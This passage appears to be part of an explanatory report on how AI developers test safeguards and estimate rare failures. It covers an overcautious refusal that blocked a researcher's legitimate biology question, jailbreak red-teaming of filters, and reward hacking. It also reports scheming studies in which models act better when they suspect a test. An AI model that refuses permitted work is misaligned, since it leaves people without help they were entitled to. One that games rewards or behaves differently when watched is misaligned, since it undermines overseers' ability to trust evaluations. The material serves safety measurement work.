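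Four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also answered the question. Quick, the molecular biologist who wrote it, graded the best answers from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 85% and the one from Opus 5 at 75%. DeepSeek's answer cost 5 cents, and Opus 5.5's refusal cost 2 cents.

This test used one question and one grader, so it can't show how often Opus 5.5 refuses such requests or which model is best at biology. It does show that a refusal can inconvenience a researcher without keeping the information from anyone. A filter prevents harm only to the extent that the model would otherwise give an attacker something they can't get elsewhere, and on this question Opus 5.5 apparently would not have.

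### Access for verified professionals

Checking who the user is can show whether a request comes from a vaccine researcher or a weapons maker when the request alone doesn't. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 from the general public is harmful, and people with bad intentions are 1,000 times as likely as others to make a certain kind of request. By Bayes' theorem, a request of that kind has about a 9% chance of being harmful. If vetting reduces the share of harmful requests to one in a million, that chance falls to 0.1%, and the developer can reasonably let the request through.

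Anthropic runs two programs of this kind, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Members can use Mythos models with looser filters in their own field, while the other safeguards stay in place. At launch in June, Anthropic expected to admit some biomedical researchers to the life-science program within weeks. Professional biologists were still waiting in August, and Anthropic did not report enrolling the first participants until Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to organizations in the United States.

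By November both programs had expanded, and security teams could also apply for looser filters on Opus 5.5 and the smaller Sonnet 5.5. Fable 5.2, the version for everyone, kept strong filters in both fields, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Verified users therefore have fewer requests blocked, but they have to apply and wait for access. Verification probably suits a large drug company better than a student or a small lab abroad, and the developer has to guard against members who misuse their access or lose control of their accounts.

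Another approach is to give defenders the results of a model's work without letting them direct the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes security products that use Mythos 5 and return only specific outputs, such as an alert or a patch. This gives attackers little opportunity to steer the model, but it also prevents defenders from steering it much when they have an unusual problem.

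Similarly, OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. For the life sciences, OpenAI offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers" whose work is beneficial.

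## How much testing does it take to show that a behavior is rare?

To show by counting that a failure happens less than once in a million trials, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure. Showing that the rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. Statistical shortcuts need far fewer trials, but they rest on assumptions that are hard to check. More trials don't help if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual.

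### The rule of three

If a failure has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − p)^n, falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. One failure raises the limit to 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

A developer who wants to pass such a test needs a system that fails much less often than the claimed rate. If the claim is one failure in a million and the test has three million trials, a system that fails once in 10 million trials still has a 26% chance of failing at least once. To pass nine times out of ten, a system could fail only about once in 28 million trials.

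Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, applied similar reasoning to a requirement often quoted for airliners, fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. For an observer with no earlier knowledge of a program that has run for t hours without failing, they put the chance that it will run for another s hours at

t / (t + s).

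If a system runs for t hours of testing without failure, the odds that it will run another t hours without failure are even. Even odds of a billion hours without failure would therefore take a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years on one machine. Strong earlier evidence could replace some of the testing, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone had such evidence for complex software.

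Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the American research institute RAND did the calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

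Developers can test language models much faster. At an assumed one cent per answer, three million answers cost $30,000 and three billion cost $30 million. But if a developer finds a failure and retrains the model, the earlier test results no longer strictly apply. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about software repairs, which can introduce new faults.

They also give figures for a command and control system whose developers repaired each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the estimated average time to the next failure grew 3.7-fold, while total testing time grew 11.7-fold. If that trend followed a power law, a tenfold increase in that average would take about 80 times the testing. Common faults show up early, so later testing finds rarer ones, and repairing each of those improves the system less.

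### One failure in 198,000 attempts

Anthropic's filter tests of January 2026 show how little a small count of failures can establish. The final filter's measured failure rate was about a quarter of the older one's, but that rate was based on a single serious failure in 198,000 attempts.

For rare events, the number of failures roughly follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is m, the chance of seeing exactly k is

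e^(−m) m^k / k!

A 95% interval runs from the m at which k or more failures would have a 2.5% chance to the m at which k or fewer would. Dividing both ends by the number of attempts gives the interval for the rate:

| Filter | Failures | Interval for the expected number | Failures per million attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older | 13 in 695,000 | 6.9 to 22.2 | 10 to 32 |
| Final | 1 in 198,000 | 0.025 to 5.6 | 0.13 to 28 |

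The intervals overlap between 10 and 28. Overlap alone doesn't rule out a real difference, but a direct comparison is also inconclusive. If both filters had the same failure rate and attackers had found 14 failures in total, there would be about a 15% chance that at most one of those failures was against the final filter.

If the final filter's true failure rate is 5 per million attempts, about two million attempts would separate the two intervals. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the 198,000 attempts took 1,736 hours. At the same pace, two million would take about 17,500 hours, or nearly nine years of full-time work for one person.

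Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat attempts as independent trials. A skilled attacker uses each failure to adjust the next attempt. Attempts came at a rate of 114 per hour, so many were probably small variations on the same idea. If the 198,000 attempts consisted of 1,000 variations on each of 198 ideas, it would be better to describe the result as one success in 198 ideas, with an interval from about 0.01% to 2.8% per idea. The failure rate also depends on who is attacking, as the outside experts' success against the earlier cascade showed.

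When people are attacking a filter, the time it takes to find a reusable jailbreak may matter more than the failure rate per attempt. The one serious failure of the final filter took 30 hours to find. Four attacks on the older pair of filters worked on all eight target questions, and these took 27 hours on average. The only attack that worked on all eight questions against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. These times are also weak evidence because there were so few successes.

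### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

Pass/fail testing counts a refusal as a success, even if the model came close to answering. Jones and colleagues instead measured each request's probability of getting an answer, then used the ten highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of requests.

Their forecast uses extreme value theory, the statistics of largest and smallest values, which is also used to estimate the height of rare floods. If P(n) is the probability for the riskiest of n requests, they assume that

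−log P(n) ∝ n^(−k),

where k is a constant fitted to the test results. For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 requests works once in a million tries and the riskiest of 1,000 works once in 10,000. The logarithm has shrunk by a third, and the method assumes it will shrink by a third again with each tenfold increase in requests.

| Requests | Chance that the riskiest one works |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in a million |
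| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 |

A developer who tested 1,000 requests once each would probably see no failure, yet the forecast would warn of trouble at a million.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000. Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of 50, so some forecasts missed by far more. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

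Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, because calculating it takes only one run of the model. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale word. In that experiment, 75% of the forecasts were correct about whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time.

The method assumes that future requests come from the same source as the test requests, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt. It also assumes that the trend continues beyond the data, and a new type of jailbreak violates both assumptions.

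### Looking where the failures are

Another way to save trials is to make failures common on purpose and then correct for having done so. In importance sampling, the tester draws answers from an altered model that misbehaves often, and weights each harmful answer x by

p(x) / q(x),

where p is its probability under the real model and q its probability under the altered one. Suppose 40% of the altered model's answers are harmful, and each is 4,000 times less likely under the real model. The real rate is then 0.4/4,000, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 contains about 200 harmful answers, whereas 500 answers from the real model would probably contain none.

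In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built such altered models by steering five small open models toward harmful answers. On 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks, their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

The ordinary samples also show that a single try can be misleading. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, using its most likely words, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. Over 10,000 tries per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering one request about spreading xenophobia, but a 19% chance of answering the most successful of 25 harmless-looking rewordings. An accurate estimate for one wording can therefore be a poor guide to how the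 model responds when other users word the same question differently.

Angell and colleagues needed access to each model's internals and used an AI judge to decide which answers were harmful. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is too low to confirm by comparison with 10,000 ordinary samples.

Importance sampling can also concentrate on inputs that cause errors. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% takes some 10 million ordinary trials. The researchers gave models school math problems in which the names and numbers could be varied, and their method gradually shifted its sampling toward the values that caused mistakes. In one problem, 82% of the errors by gpt-oss-20b occurred when a fraction was 2/7. Because errors clustered in this way, the method needed up to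 156 times fewer trials for the same precision, though in another case it needed only about four times fewer.

The method uses failures from earlier batches to choose where to concentrate, so it has no basis for choosing if those batches contain none. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures. The real failure rates they measured were mostly between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

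### Estimating rare outputs from a model's internals

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for a method that might estimate how rare a failure is without finding one. They tried to estimate how often random inputs would make a particular token the most likely next one in models with one, two or four layers. They used 4.3 billion samples for each model and type of input to establish the true probabilities, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Each method could use only 65,536 runs of the model.

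One method works on the activations just before the model chooses a token. It splits each sample's activations into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns n samples into n² combinations, so 65,536 samples yield about 4.3 billion. The tester then counts how many of these would produce the rare token.

This works well only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent. In the experiments, the method beat ordinary sampling but did worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton still expect methods based on a model's internals to be useful when triggering inputs are too hard to find. They also acknowledge that single tokens are an unrealistic target, since a developer could filter them out.

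Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tried another approach on the same small models. Their method splits a rare event into a series of more common ones:

1. Draw a batch of activations and score how close each comes to producing the rare token.
2. Keep the closest ones and discard the rest.
3. Copy those that remain and vary the copies at random, without letting any fall below the score already reached.
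4. Repeat until some produce the token, then multiply together the shares kept at each stage.

If each stage keeps a tenth of its samples, estimating a one-in-a-billion probability takes nine stages. At 1,000 samples per stage, that is about 9,000 samples, whereas the rule of three requires three billion failure-free trials. Each further tenfold drop in probability adds one stage, but errors accumulate across stages, so keeping the same precision takes somewhat larger batches.

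Parulekar and Liu found that, on the rarest tokens, importance sampling often estimated a probability of zero because it found no triggering input. The method that recombines activations tended to overestimate the probability. Their own method was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. For a safety test, an overestimate may be better than an underestimate.

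*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea without access to a model's internals. It estimates how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write excessively long answers, sometimes with only 200 trials. Length suits the method because every answer is some measurable distance from the limit. A refusal may not show how close the model was to helping. The prompts come from an artificial distribution, so the results don't estimate how often users would see the behavior.

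These methods all need fewer trials because they make assumptions about failures the tester has not seen. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that earlier methods of this kind do not guarantee accuracy. The rule of three needs many more trials, but it does offer that guarantee when the trials are independent.

### When the model recognizes the test

Testing is harder still when the unwanted behavior is deception. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models to reason about written rules against deception before acting. They wanted to reduce covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts relevant information. On 26 tests unlike the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

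That is roughly a 30-fold reduction, or one and a half nines. The training also largely stopped models from pursuing a hidden goal that the researchers had trained into them, but further attacks still brought out misbehavior.

The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. The researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognizing tests. If a model recognized 90% of the tests and always behaved well in those, a measured rate of 0.4% would mean a rate of 4% in situations it took to be real. Running ten times as many of the same tests would only make the misleading 0.4% estimate more precise.

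At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested a way to make evaluations look more like real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they took the beginnings of real ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next answer. Models suspected a test about as often in these simulations as in real traffic, and much less often than in traditional evaluations.

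The researchers predicted how common 20 kinds of misbehavior would be after GPT-5.4's release, including deception about the use of tools. Across this and two earlier releases, most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the measured rate. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the rewards used in training. It was 21 times too low, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 instead of 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and real environments, especially in how tools behaved.

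For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that misbehavior rates would stay the same as the previous model's. It beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by at least half.

The rule of three still applies to realistic tests. Williams and colleagues expected to detect a new misbehavior only if its rate was at least about 0.003%, and ruling out that rate takes about 100,000 conversations without the misbehavior. At ChatGPT's 2.5 billion messages a day, the same rate would mean 75,000 cases daily.

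### Which runs out first, suppression or testing?

Suppression is likely to be the limiting factor for training and longer reasoning, while testing probably will be for filters and repeated checks. The growth rates below combine the testing figures with earlier estimates, some of which extrapolate from only two measurements.

| Method | What each tenfold cut in failures takes | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
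| Counting failure-free trials | 10 times the trials | Exact for rare, independent failures |
| Finding and fixing faults | About 80 times the testing | Trend in one software system |
| Repeated independent checks | A fixed number of extra checks | Wald's theory and a puzzle with a million steps |
| Training on direct refusals | About 30 times the examples | Two measurements on a 7B model |
| Longer reasoning against planted instructions | About 200,000 times the reasoning | Two measurements on QwQ-32B |

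Training on 1,000 direct refusals gave a miss rate of 0.5%, which takes only about 600 clean answers to demonstrate. If the trend held, cutting the rate tenfold twice more would take 900,000 training examples and probably further damage the model's reasoning. Demonstrating the lower rate would be easier, since it would take only 60,000 clean answers.

Repeated checks can make errors rare with far less work than it takes to show that they are rare. If the checks are independent and each is right 90% of the time, an average of 11 checks per decision can cut errors to one in 390 million. Demonstrating that rate by counting would take more than a billion decisions without an error.

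A developer could instead test each layer separately. Showing that a filter misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 attacks takes about 3,000 trials without a miss. If two such filters made independent errors, together they would miss fewer than one in a million. But Littlewood and Strigini report that separately written programs for the same task tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A few thousand trials would usually not reveal a shared weakness that affects one attack in a million, so measuring how often both filters fail on the same attack still requires the long test that the developer hoped to avoid.

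Tests by skilled people become impractical much sooner. At the pace of Anthropic's final round, three million attempts would take about 26,000 hours, or 13 years of full-time work for one person. Each new filter or model might require repeating the whole test, and the result would apply only to attackers like the people hired.

After release, real traffic provides far more trials, but someone has to recognize the failures. In traffic like ChatGPT's, a failure that occurs once in a billion messages would happen two or three times a day, and even an accurate grader would probably raise so many false alarms that those cases would be hard to find.
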